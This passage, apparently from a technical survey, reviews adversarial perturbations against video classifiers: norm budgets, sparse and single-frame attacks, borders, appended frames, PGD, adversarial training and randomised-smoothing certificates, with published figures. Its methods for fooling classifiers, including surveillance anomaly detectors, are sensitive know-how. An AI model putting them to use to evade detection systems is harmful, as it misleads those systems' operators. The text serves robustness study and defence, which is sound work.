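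For a single frame, an l2 budget of 12.2 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 both allow a change of 8 grey levels everywhere. The l2 budget also allows a 7 by 7 square to turn from black to white, which the l-infinity budget does not. Turning the square white changes 147 values by 1 each, giving an l2 size of 12.1. The conversion matches the two budgets only for evenly spread changes. In general, the l2 size lies between the l-infinity size and √d times that size, where d is the number of values.

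In video, neither a fixed l2 budget nor one that grows with clip length treats short and long clips alike. If the budget stays at 12.2 while the clip grows from one frame to sixteen, a perturbation spread evenly over the clip can change each value by only 2 grey levels instead of 8. If the budget rises to 48.7 to restore the 8 levels, a search could concentrate the whole perturbation in one frame and change every value there by 32 levels.

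Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that their scaling preserves the average ratio of the size of an image to the size of its perturbation, and suggest that it could therefore correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They treat finding a norm that faithfully reflects perception as a separate project.

### Per-frame limits and averages

One way to deal with length is to limit each frame separately, for example by requiring ‖δ_t‖₂ ≤ 12.2 for every t. The limit then means the same thing in a clip of any length, and a search can't change one frame more by changing another less. In the linear example, a limit of 1 per frame allows a rise of 5 + 1 = 6. But changing one frame doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so this constraint gives no reason to keep any frames clean. It also still allows the 7 by 7 square, now in all sixteen frames.

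Dividing a perturbation's l1 norm by the number of values in the clip gives the mean absolute change. If every value changes by the same amount, this mean doesn't depend on the clip's length. But a bound of 1 grey level on the mean over sixteen frames also permits a change of 16 grey levels throughout one frame if the other fifteen are unchanged.

Averaging over only the changed frames would reveal that concentration. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) describes a search that uses such an average to decide how many frames to alter. It leaves each frame clean in turn and checks whether the label is still wrong and how probable that label is. If the wrong label keeps a high probability without a frame, that frame is unimportant. The search then tries smaller and smaller sets of frames, as long as the mean absolute change on the selected frames stays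 below a fixed bound. A mean of 2 grey levels over the altered frames could describe one frame or forty, so a reader also needs to know how many frames were altered.

### Few frames in a recurrent model

In a 2018 study, Wei and colleagues used the l2,1 norm to look for perturbations that change few frames. They worked with UCF101, which has 13,320 videos, including more than 8,000 for training and more than 3,000 for testing. In their classifier, a convolutional network (CNN) turned each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent network (RNN) read these lists in order while updating an internal state. The classifier then averaged the results over the frames to choose a label.

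Their full objective was the averaged penalty form for N videos, with a mask M added:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\odot\delta\|_{2,1} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\Big[1-p_{y_n}\big(X_n+M\odot\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here M is the temporal mask, an array with 1s in the frames that may change and 0s in the others. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so multiplying by M sets the perturbation to zero in the frames that may not change.

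The l2,1 norm discourages changes to many frames, but Wei and colleagues explain in the conference version that it leaves the number of altered frames to the optimisation, while the mask lets the researcher choose it. The mask also guarantees that the changes in the excluded frames are exactly zero, whereas the changes in the unmasked experiments fell to almost zero in the later frames.

The optimisation could not start from a zero perturbation, because the gradient of ‖δ_t‖₂ is δ_t/‖δ_t‖₂, which is zero divided by zero when the frame is unperturbed. Wei and colleagues started from 0.0001 instead.

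In the main experiment, the videos had 40 frames and the mask allowed changes to all of them, or to the first 8, 4 or 1:

| Frames that could change | Share of frames left clean | Fooling rate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 90% | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

The fooling rate stayed at 100 per cent when only a fifth of the frames could change, and changing a single frame was enough to fool the model on more than half of the videos. But the mean change rose about 28-fold from the top row to the bottom. It is probably measured in grey levels, since values on a scale from 0 to 1 could not differ by 1.93 on average.

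The mean probably covers only the frames that could change. If it covered all 40, the single altered frame in the last row would have changed by about 77 grey levels on average, but Wei and colleagues describe such frames as indistinguishable from the originals.

Changing fewer frames did not make the perturbation smaller overall on either reading of the mean, because each of those frames changed much more. The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both have a fooling rate of 100 per cent. If the mean covers only the changeable frames, the total change rose from 40 × 0.0698 = 2.8 to 8 × 0.6145 = 4.9. If it covers all the frames, the total rose almost ninefold.

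These figures don't show whether the result is harder to see. Wei and colleagues judged from pictures of the altered frames that the changes were imperceptible. They did not report a test with viewers, who might notice a brief, strong change more easily than a weak, steady one.

### How recurrence carries a change forward

A recurrent network computes its state at frame t from that frame and the state at frame t − 1. A change to frame 1 can therefore alter every later state and affect all 40 outputs in the average, while a change to the last frame can affect only one.

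Wei and colleagues found that the network still labelled each of the final 20 frames of one video wrongly, even though the perturbation there was almost zero. When plain l2 replaced l2,1, the perturbation also shrank over time, though not to zero. This suggests that the bias towards early frames comes from the network, and that the l2,1 norm turns a weak bias into a selection of frames to perturb.

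The l2,1 norm of δ depends on which values share a frame but not on the order of the frames. The other four measures do not depend on frame order either.

The effect of a change can also fade in later frames. In one of four examples with only the first 8 frames altered, the network labelled the last 4 frames correctly again. The conference version adds four examples in which the altered frames were chosen at random. The attack still worked, so the altered frames don't have to come first.

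To compare ways of combining frames, Wei and colleagues also tested a basic recurrent network, two types with longer memory (LSTM and GRU), and a model without recurrence that averaged the frames. They altered the first 20 of 40 frames, this time under an l2 penalty, because l2,1 would have left some of the 20 nearly clean and so reduced the effect on the rest. When computed on the model under attack, perturbations misled the basic recurrent network on 95.2 per cent of videos, the LSTM and the GRU on 100 per cent, and the averaging model on 87.3 per cent. Perturbations computed on the LSTM misled the GRU on 97.1 per cent, the basic recurrent network on 84.1 per cent and the averaging model on 76.8 per cent.

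Wei and colleagues attribute this order to memory, which fits the results. However, the rate is still 87.3 per cent for a model that carries nothing from one frame to the next, so recurrence helps the perturbation but isn't necessary when half of the frames change.

### One frame in models without recurrence

More recent classifiers often have no recurrent part, so it was not obvious that changing one frame would work on them. A rough prediction comes from Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, who studied still images. They let a search change only a random subset of an image's values and measured how often it succeeded. For l-infinity and l2 budgets, success depended on a single combination of the budget and the share of values that could change:

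$$\varepsilon \times (\text{share})^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

If the loss has roughly the same slope magnitude a for each of the k values a search may change, the dual (lq) norm of the gradient is about a·k^(1/q). Under an l-infinity bound, q is 1, so a search that may change only one frame in 32 needs about 32 times the budget to be as successful as one that may change every frame. Under an l2 bound, q is 2, so it needs √32, or about 5.7, times the budget.

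The rule assumes that the changeable values are a random sample, and video frames may differ greatly in importance. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, tested this with three classifiers and 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400. They limited the perturbation to one frame of a 32-frame clip under an l-infinity budget, and measured the fooling rate for each position. They then compared the results for the most vulnerable frame with their own implementation of Wei and colleagues' method:

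| Classifier | 2 grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 | Wei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

By the rule for random subsets, changing one frame by 2 grey levels should be about as effective as changing all 32 by one-sixteenth of a grey level. Hwang and colleagues did not test the 32-frame change, but their analysis shows that a single frame can have much more influence than the average frame. In I3D, two early steps each halve the number of time positions, reducing 32 frames to 8 positions. The first step combines five frames at a time, with average weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so it depends mostly on the fifth. Every fourth frame from 3 to 31 was far more vulnerable than the rest.

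SlowFast has two branches, one that reads all 32 frames and one that reads only every fourth. Its vulnerable frames were the eight that both branches read. The early steps of ir-CSN skip no frames, and its vulnerability was spread much more evenly across them. With a budget of 16 grey levels, attacking even its least vulnerable frame gave a fooling rate of 75.4 per cent.

In these results, one frame may be enough either because a recurrent network can carry the effect of a change into later frames, or because the model's design gives some frames extra weight, as in I3D and SlowFast. The last column of the table is weaker evidence because Hwang and colleagues don't report the size of the perturbations from Wei and colleagues' method, so the perturbations being compared may not be equal in size.

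An l2 search could spread the perturbation over all 32 frames of the clip. At the same l2 size, a change of 2 grey levels in one frame becomes a change of 0.35 grey levels in every frame, and an ordinary 8-bit file would round that smaller change away.

Hwang and colleagues asked 15 people whether they could see a difference between original and altered versions. Viewers often noticed the larger changes in a still image of the altered frame. When they saw the same frame in a video, they reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos.

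### Strong changes to a few pixels

The measures so far, apart from l0, limit the size of the changes. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (2021) contrasts such perturbations, which usually cover the whole video, with patches that change one region. *LocalStyleFool* (2024) calls changes under an lp limit "restricted" and uses "unrestricted" for patches, altered styles, extra frames and similar methods. It describes most unrestricted changes as much too obvious, partly because large patches can cover the action the classifier is meant to recognise.

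An l0 budget limits how many pixels can change but not how much each one changes. Li and Wang report in *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* that a universal perturbation of 1 per cent of a video's pixels reduced a classifier's accuracy to 5 per cent or less on UCF101 and on HMDB51, a collection of clips in 51 action categories. In a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels, 1 per cent is about 8,000 pixels. Li and Wang describe sparse changes as perceptible and larger than dense ones.

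Finding the best set of pixels is hard because there are far too many sets to try them all. If the score is linear and each value has equal room to move, the best set is the values with the steepest slopes. For other models, researchers can replace the count with the l1 norm, which also tends to produce zeros. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* explains this geometrically. In two dimensions, the points with an l1 norm of at most 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Solutions often fall at a corner, where one of the two values is zero. The corresponding l2 shape is a circle, which has no corners and is the same in every direction.

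### Borders

In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) left the original picture untouched and put a thin coloured border around it. They computed one border for all videos and used it in every frame. Its pixels could take any valid colour, so the border's width, W, limits the perturbation instead of ε.

They tested the method on UCF101 with a classifier that reads 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels. Its accuracy was 85.95 per cent on clean videos, and fell as follows:

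| Border | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 84.94% | 84.73% | 84.75% | 84.59% |
| Random colours | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| Optimised colours | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

The black and random borders hardly affected the classifier, so the damage came from the choice of colours and not from the border's presence. At width 4 the border has 1,856 pixels, or about 13 per cent of the enlarged frame.

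The enlarged frame is 120 by 120 pixels, so X′ and X are arrays of different shapes. The difference X′ − X is therefore undefined, and the perturbation has no norm. We could define the difference by treating the clip with a black border as the clean video. The border could then have an l2 norm of up to 298, compared with 26 for a change of 8/255 to every pixel value in the same clip.

Another solution is to overwrite the outermost pixels instead of adding new ones, which keeps the input's shape and gives the perturbation an ordinary l0 count. Żołna and colleagues tried this on still images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A border one pixel wide reduced accuracy to 43.78 per cent when it overwrote the image's edge and to 10.53 per cent when it was added outside the image. With a four-pixel border, the results were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.10 per cent respectively.

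### Appended frames

In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a few dummy frames to videos, such as a black screen with the words "thanks for watching", and perturbed only those. The original video has T frames and the new one has T + ΔT, so the two arrays have different shapes. They therefore defined the perturbation as the difference between the dummy frames before and after alteration, and applied an l-infinity penalty to it.

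The main comparison added two dummy frames and used perturbations of the original footage as a baseline. Both methods fooled the P3D classifier on every UCF-101 video tested. The average absolute change per altered frame was 0.02 for the dummy frames and 0.20 for the original footage. For the C3D classifier, the averages were 0.14 and 0.24, and the fooling rates were 97.3 and 99.5 per cent, respectively.

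These averages leave out the largest change, which is the addition of the dummy frames. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this change would be very large if measured pixel by pixel, but argue that most viewers would take the frames for an ordinary ending. The averages are low only if the dummy frames count as part of the clean video. A test that limits changes to within 8/255 of the original clip gives no information about added frames like these.

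The dummy frames may also help the attack succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest that identical frames make different videos more alike to the classifier and so bring them closer to the boundary between labels. Consistent with this, a universal perturbation of the dummy frames misled P3D on 98.4 per cent of UCF-101 videos, compared with 20.7 per cent for a universal perturbation of the original footage. But for a CNN combined with an LSTM, the dummy frames did worse on HMDB-51, at 45.7 against 69.6 per cent. They also did worse in targeted searches on UCF-101 with one version of I3D, succeeding on 27.4 per cent of videos, compared with 84.6 per cent for the baseline.

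## Searching within the budget, and proving that no solution exists there

A norm and a budget determine which perturbations a search may use, but not whether any of them changes the model's output. Exact methods can answer that question only for fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. A 16-frame clip has 2.4 million input values alone. For large networks, researchers therefore either search for a perturbation that succeeds or try to prove that the budget contains none.

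### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for the fixed-budget form is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a zero or random perturbation and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current modified video, and change δ slightly in a direction that improves the objective.
2. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget. This is the projection.
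3. Clip the modified video to the valid range of pixel values.

For an untargeted search under an l-infinity budget, Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, write the first two operations as

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla \ell(X+\delta_i,\,y)\big)\Big]$$

where α is the step size, Π_ε is the projection, and the sign function replaces each slope by +1, −1 or 0. A targeted search uses the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method has "descent" in its name even though an untargeted search climbs.

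The step uses the sign of the gradient because an l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so a value with a gentle slope should move as far as one with a steep slope. Under an l2 budget, the step is usually α times the gradient divided by its l2 norm, which moves values with steep slopes further.

A single step from zero with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. If the model were linear, this step would give the best l-infinity perturbation (apart from clipping). In a deep network the gradient changes as the video changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

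### Projections for l-infinity, l2 and l2,1

The l-infinity projection limits each value on its own:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta)_i = \min\big(\varepsilon,\ \max(-\varepsilon,\ \delta_i)\big)$$

With a budget of 8 grey levels, a change of 11 becomes 8 and a change of −3 stays as it is. The l2 projection shrinks the whole array by one factor if it is too large:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2\big)$$

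The l2 projection scales every change by the same factor, so it weakens the perturbation but keeps its pattern. For example, the perturbation (3, 4) has an l2 norm of 5, and a budget of 2.5 reduces it to (1.5, 2). The l-infinity projection can alter the pattern, because it reduces only the changes that exceed the budget.

The l2,1 projection works on whole frames. If the l2 sizes of the frames add up to more than ε, it reduces each frame's size by the same amount τ:

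$$\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta)_t = \max\big(0,\ 1 - \tau/\|\delta_t\|_2\big)\,\delta_t$$

The amount τ is whatever makes the new sizes add up to ε. Any perturbation of size τ or less becomes exactly zero. Suppose three frames have perturbations of sizes 5, 3 and 1, and the budget ε is 6. The sizes add up to 9, so τ is 1 and the new sizes are 4, 2 and 0. With a budget of 3, τ is 2.5 and the new sizes are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. An l2 projection would multiply all three by the same factor and leave none of them at zero.

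The same shrinking operation solves the penalty form with λ‖δ‖₂,₁. After a gradient step of size α, it reduces the size of each frame's perturbation by αλ. A clean frame with gradient g_t first moves by α‖g_t‖₂ and then shrinks by αλ, so it stays clean unless ‖g_t‖₂ is above λ, the same threshold as in the linear example. The operation also works when δ is zero, where the l2,1 norm has no gradient. Ordinary gradient steps tend to bring a frame's perturbation close to zero without reaching it, which may be why the later frames in Wei and colleagues' unmasked experiments had perturbations that were almost zero but not exactly zero.

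Under l2, the result depends on whether clipping to the valid range comes before or after projecting onto the budget. For example, with two clean values of 1 and 0 on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.5, and a proposed change of (0.6, 0.8), projecting first gives (0.3, 0.4). The first value is already at its maximum, so clipping then gives (0, 0.4), which leaves a fifth of the budget unused. Clipping first gives (0, 0.8), and projecting then gives (0, 0.5), which uses the full budget. Under l-infinity the order makes no difference, because both operations limit each value separately.

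### Rounding and compression

PGD treats pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels. If the clean video comes from such a file and the l-infinity budget is a whole number of grey levels, rounding can't push a change over the budget, and changes already at the limit stay the same. With a budget of 2.5 grey levels, rounding may turn a change of 2.5 into 3, which exceeds the budget.

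Rounding has larger effects on evenly spread l2 perturbations. A change of 0.6 grey levels in every value becomes 1, which increases the l2 size by two-thirds, and a change of 0.4 disappears. In a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation that changes every value equally disappears if its l2 size on the 0 to 1 scale is below about 3. Researchers have to test the rounded video to find out whether a saved file misleads the model, since the array that PGD returned may behave differently.

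Lossy video compression changes the perturbation further, by discarding detail. Kinfu and Vidal included it as an existing defence in an experiment on 100 videos from UCF101. They averaged the classifier's accuracy over three settings of each search:

| Perturbation | Accuracy without compression | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Whole frames in order of importance, one step | 0% | 48.6% |
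| Whole frames in order of importance, repeated steps | 0% | 50.0% |
| A rectangular patch | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| The border of the frame | 0% | 10.0% |
| A uniform colour shift in each frame | 42.3% | 40.3% |

Compression restored about half of the accuracy against perturbations of whole frames, but did nothing against the patch or the colour shifts. The colour shifts probably survived because they contain no fine detail for compression to remove. The figures in the last column may be too optimistic, since a search that accounts for compression could find perturbations that survive it.

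### Choosing the step size

Besides the budget, PGD has two settings, the step size α and the number of steps. Kinfu and Vidal studied how these affect attacks on the video classifier 3D ResNeXt-101. They took a version trained on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos in 700 categories, and trained it further on UCF101, where it classified 92.3 per cent of clean test videos correctly. They then ran l-infinity PGD with many combinations of settings and recorded the loss each combination reached.

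Only a narrow range of step sizes gave the highest loss. The best step was about 1 for a budget of 4 and about 1.8 for a budget of 8, apparently in grey levels. Across budgets from 1 to 12, the best step grew linearly with the budget:

$$\hat\alpha \approx 0.2\,(\varepsilon + 1)$$

Below a certain step size the perturbations were very weak, partly because the steps couldn't add up to the full budget. Twenty steps of 0.1 can move a value by at most 2 grey levels, out of a budget of 8. With steps of 1.8, a value can reach the limit in five steps.

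Steps above the best size also gave a lower loss, and beyond 2ε the loss stopped depending on the step size. With a budget of ε = 8 and a step of 16 or more, a value with a nonzero slope reaches or passes the limit on one side at every step, wherever it started. The projection then sets it to exactly 8 or −8, so every larger step gives the same result and the search can only move such values between those two limits.

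The formula comes from one classifier and one dataset, so other models may need different step sizes. "Best" means the setting that reached the highest loss in the comparison, and a stronger perturbation may still exist within the budget. A researcher who uses one fixed step size for all budgets, or takes it from another paper, can overestimate a model's robustness.

### When a search fails

Anyone can confirm a successful search by running the model on the modified video, but a failed search is much harder to interpret. PGD follows the slope from its starting point, and it may stop at a perturbation that no small step improves even though a better one exists elsewhere in the budget. Cohen and colleagues write that, for most models trained to resist perturbations, one can only say that a particular search found nothing. Stronger searches later defeated many proposed defences.

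Sometimes the model gives PGD no useful gradient. Suppose a classifier first rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 16 grey levels. A very small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. But a change of 8 grey levels can still push many values to the next multiple. This kind of problem is called obfuscated gradients, and Kinfu and Vidal note that it has made several defences falsely appear robust.

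The loss can also direct the search to the wrong part of the video. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, describe this problem in models that look for unusual events, such as accidents, in surveillance footage. These models give each frame a score s_i, but their training data often has only one label for a whole video. The usual loss therefore depends only on the highest score in the video, and its gradient is

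$$\nabla_X\,\ell\big(\max_i s_i,\ y\big) = \ell' \cdot \nabla_X s_j$$

where j is the frame with the highest score and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to that score. If each score depends only on its own frame, the gradient is zero in every frame except j.

In a video without unusual events, a search based on this loss tries to raise the highest score. Frame j moves further ahead of the others at each step, so the search never changes any other frame. The model may then raise one false alarm and judge the remaining frames correctly, which looks like robustness in a frame-by-frame test. Nafez and colleagues instead follow the slope of every frame's score, upwards for normal frames and downwards for unusual ones, and report that this is a stronger test. They also tried replacing the maximum with a smoother function that gives several frames some influence, which worked better but still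 couldn't reduce the performance of undefended models to zero. Their main concern is training, because a model that learns from perturbations based on the maximum becomes robust only in the frames that had the highest scores.

A robustness curve needs a separate search at every budget, because a perturbation computed for one budget can't just be resized for another. Resizing does work for a linear model, where the best l-infinity perturbation at 8/255 is half of the best one at 16/255. But in *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that it worked poorly for image-language models. Perturbations computed for 16/255 succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time at that budget, but only 2.6 to 5.3 per cent of the time when rescaled or clipped to 8/255. Perturbations computed for 8/255 from the outset succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time.

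One useful check on a search is to increase the budget until success is certain. On the 0 to 1 scale, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every video into the same plain grey clip. The model then gives every video the same label, so its accuracy on a set with 101 equally common categories is at most 1 per cent. If accuracy is still well above that after a search at this budget, the search has missed perturbations that would have worked.

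### Training on the perturbations that a search finds

Adversarial training uses the search to make a model more robust. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on clean videos. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_\theta(X+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where the expectation is the average over the training data. The inner problem is the untargeted fixed-budget form again. In practice, a program runs PGD on each batch of videos with the parameters fixed, then updates the parameters on the modified videos and moves on to the next batch. The model changes after every update, so it needs new perturbations each time.

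Kinfu and Vidal trained their classifier in this way with several budgets and step sizes. They then tested each version with PGD at the best step size for each test budget. The accuracies were:

| Training | Clean | Test budget 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| Budget 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Budget 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
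| Budget 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Budget 8, best step for the search | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| Budget 8, half the best step | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |

Kinfu and Vidal state in their abstract that training with a smaller budget than the test budget gives better robustness. These results only partly support this claim. At a test budget of 8, training at 8 gave 23.3 per cent accuracy and training at 4 gave 19.9 per cent, so the smaller budget was worse. At a test budget of 12, training at 8 and at 12 gave almost the same accuracy, and at a test budget of 15, the model trained at 12 did best. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend training at the test budget when it is known. The case for smaller budgets is stronger if clean accuracy matters too. Training at 8 instead of 12 almost doubled accuracy on clean videos without reducing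 accuracy at a test budget of 12.

Surprisingly, training with the step size that found the strongest perturbations produced one of the worst models, with an accuracy of only 28.8 per cent on clean videos. Kinfu and Vidal cite earlier work in which very strong perturbations made training fail altogether. Gradually raising the budget from 0 to 12 during training worked better than lowering it from 12 to 0. The model trained with a rising budget reached 61.1 per cent on clean videos and 29.2 per cent at a test budget of 8, compared with 47.8 and 11.5 per cent for the other.

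They report much higher accuracies for a system in which another network first tries to remove the perturbation. When the two networks were trained jointly, accuracy at a test budget of 8 was 63.8 per cent. But Kinfu and Vidal point out that the test search didn't attack the cleaning network. A white-box adversary would know both networks and could search for perturbations that survive the cleaning, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

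Adversarial training takes a lot of compute. With a ten-step search, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. A single-step search reduces this to two, but the model may learn to resist only single-step perturbations and remain vulnerable to those found by longer searches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, try to avoid this problem in video classifiers.

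Their method first splits a video into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blurring removed. It shifts the detail by several frames and adds it back to the blurred video, so that the model learns to rely less on fine detail, where they observe that perturbations often concentrate. A second version of the video receives a larger shift and some spatial mixing. The method computes a single-step perturbation for each version, and an extra loss term penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two. In a test at 16/255 with one classifier, accuracy was about 20 per cent with single-step training alone, about 27 per cent with the shifted detail added, and about 32 per cent with the full method.

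Wang and colleagues trained the models below on UCF101 with a budget of 8/255. They tested them at larger budgets with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several searches. "Adaptive" is Kinfu and Vidal's method of choosing budgets during training according to how much loss each one causes:

| Model | Training | Clean | 10/255 | 16/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.10% | 2.42% | 0.77% | not given |
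| 3D ResNet-18 | Multi-step PGD | 42.53% | 30.44% | 24.51% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18 | Adaptive | 41.10% | 32.09% | 26.15% | 130 min |
| 3D ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 44.51% | 35.71% | 31.32% | 40 min |
| Video Swin Transformer | Ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | 1.98% | not given |
| Video Swin Transformer | Multi-step PGD | 40.22% | 27.14% | 22.09% | 372 min |
| Video Swin Transformer | Adaptive | 42.42% | 27.03% | 20.55% | 411 min |
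| Video Swin Transformer | Wang and colleagues | 61.65% | 46.15% | 37.25% | 115 min |

Wang and colleagues' method was faster than multi-step PGD and adaptive training and more accurate in every column, although ordinary training made the 3D ResNet-18 more accurate on clean videos. However, even the best of these models misclassified more than half of the videos at 10/255, and the ordinarily trained versions had much lower clean accuracies than Kinfu and Vidal's 92.3 per cent. The results may not apply to classifiers with extensive earlier training.

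Wang and colleagues also tested the models with PGD alone, and some of the results differed greatly from those under AutoAttack. Another classifier, a 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with multi-step PGD, had an accuracy at 16/255 of 33.08 per cent under PGD and 16.70 per cent under AutoAttack, so reporting only the PGD figure would have made the model look about twice as robust.

Another problem with the PGD figures is that the Video Swin Transformer trained with multi-step PGD is more accurate under PGD at 10/255 (43.74 per cent) than on clean videos (40.22 per cent). Worst-case accuracy within any budget can't exceed clean accuracy, because a search can always leave the video unchanged. Either the search made some videos easier to classify or the two figures come from different conditions. But AutoAttack isn't always the stronger test. On the ordinary 3D ResNet-18 at 10/255, PGD reduced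 accuracy to 1.21 per cent and AutoAttack to 2.42 per cent.

The best version of the pre-activation classifier's accuracy fell from 44.18 per cent on clean videos to 39.23 per cent at 10/255 and 37.58 per cent at 16/255. Such a slow decline could mean that the model is robust, or that even AutoAttack cannot easily find a useful gradient. Tests at far larger budgets could distinguish between these explanations.

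### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues developed a way to prove that no perturbation below a certain l2 size changes the output. They turn any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a video or an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, labels each copy with f, and returns the most common label. The noise is independent across values and has standard deviation σ.

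Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to X + δ whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below the certified radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

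The proof considers the least favourable base classifier. Suppose that there are two labels and that we know only p_A. Adding δ to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, Cohen and colleagues show that the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original label falls from p_A to

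$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well. The argument requires no knowledge of the network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size. It also can't be improved without more information about f, because the flat-boundary classifier really does change its label just beyond the radius.

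The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the original f may still be easy to mislead. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates a lower bound from random samples. This introduces a small chance of error, usually 0.1 per cent in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

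More noise allows a larger radius but makes classification harder. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67 per cent of images correctly, and 49 per cent were certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5. To certify a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44 per cent and certified accuracy to 12 per cent. Each image took 110 seconds to certify.

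A model's worst-case accuracy at a given budget is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy that remains after a search, provided that both refer to the same model and norm.

### Certificates for video

In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) applied randomised smoothing to video. Their base classifier was again a 3D ResNeXt-101 trained on UCF101, which was about 86 per cent accurate on clean videos. It splits a video into chunks of 8 or 16 frames and averages its scores over them. Besides ordinary smoothing, they tried a version that takes several overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames, adds independent noise to each, and combines the scores by taking the mean or the maximum.

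Joshi and colleagues used noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Memory limits restricted them to 1,000 noisy copies per video, compared with 100,000 in their image experiments. At their stated failure probability of 0.001 per cent, the certified radius can't exceed about 2.3σ even if every copy receives the correct label. The highest possible radii at the three noise levels are therefore about 0.57, 1.14 and 2.28. They report that combining sub-videos gave higher certified accuracies than ordinary smoothing, particularly with the mean, but that the video certificates remained far below those for images. Noise often caused what they call catastrophic losses of accuracy.

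The radii for overlapping sub-videos may also be too large. For example, if a linear classifier's boundary is at distance d from the video and four sub-videos overlap completely, averaging the scores over four independent noise samples halves the effect of the noise. But the formula still uses the full σ, so it gives a radius of 2d, although a perturbation slightly larger than d changes the label. In general, k overlapping sub-videos could inflate the radius by a factor of up to √k. The problem doesn't affect sub-videos that don't overlap, or ordinary smoothing.

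Even a correct l2 radius guarantees little about small changes to every pixel. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as a change of 255 grey levels to one pixel, 25 levels to 100 pixels or 8 levels to 1,000 pixels. By the earlier conversion between norms, an l2 radius of 1 on the 16-frame clip guarantees an l-infinity budget of only

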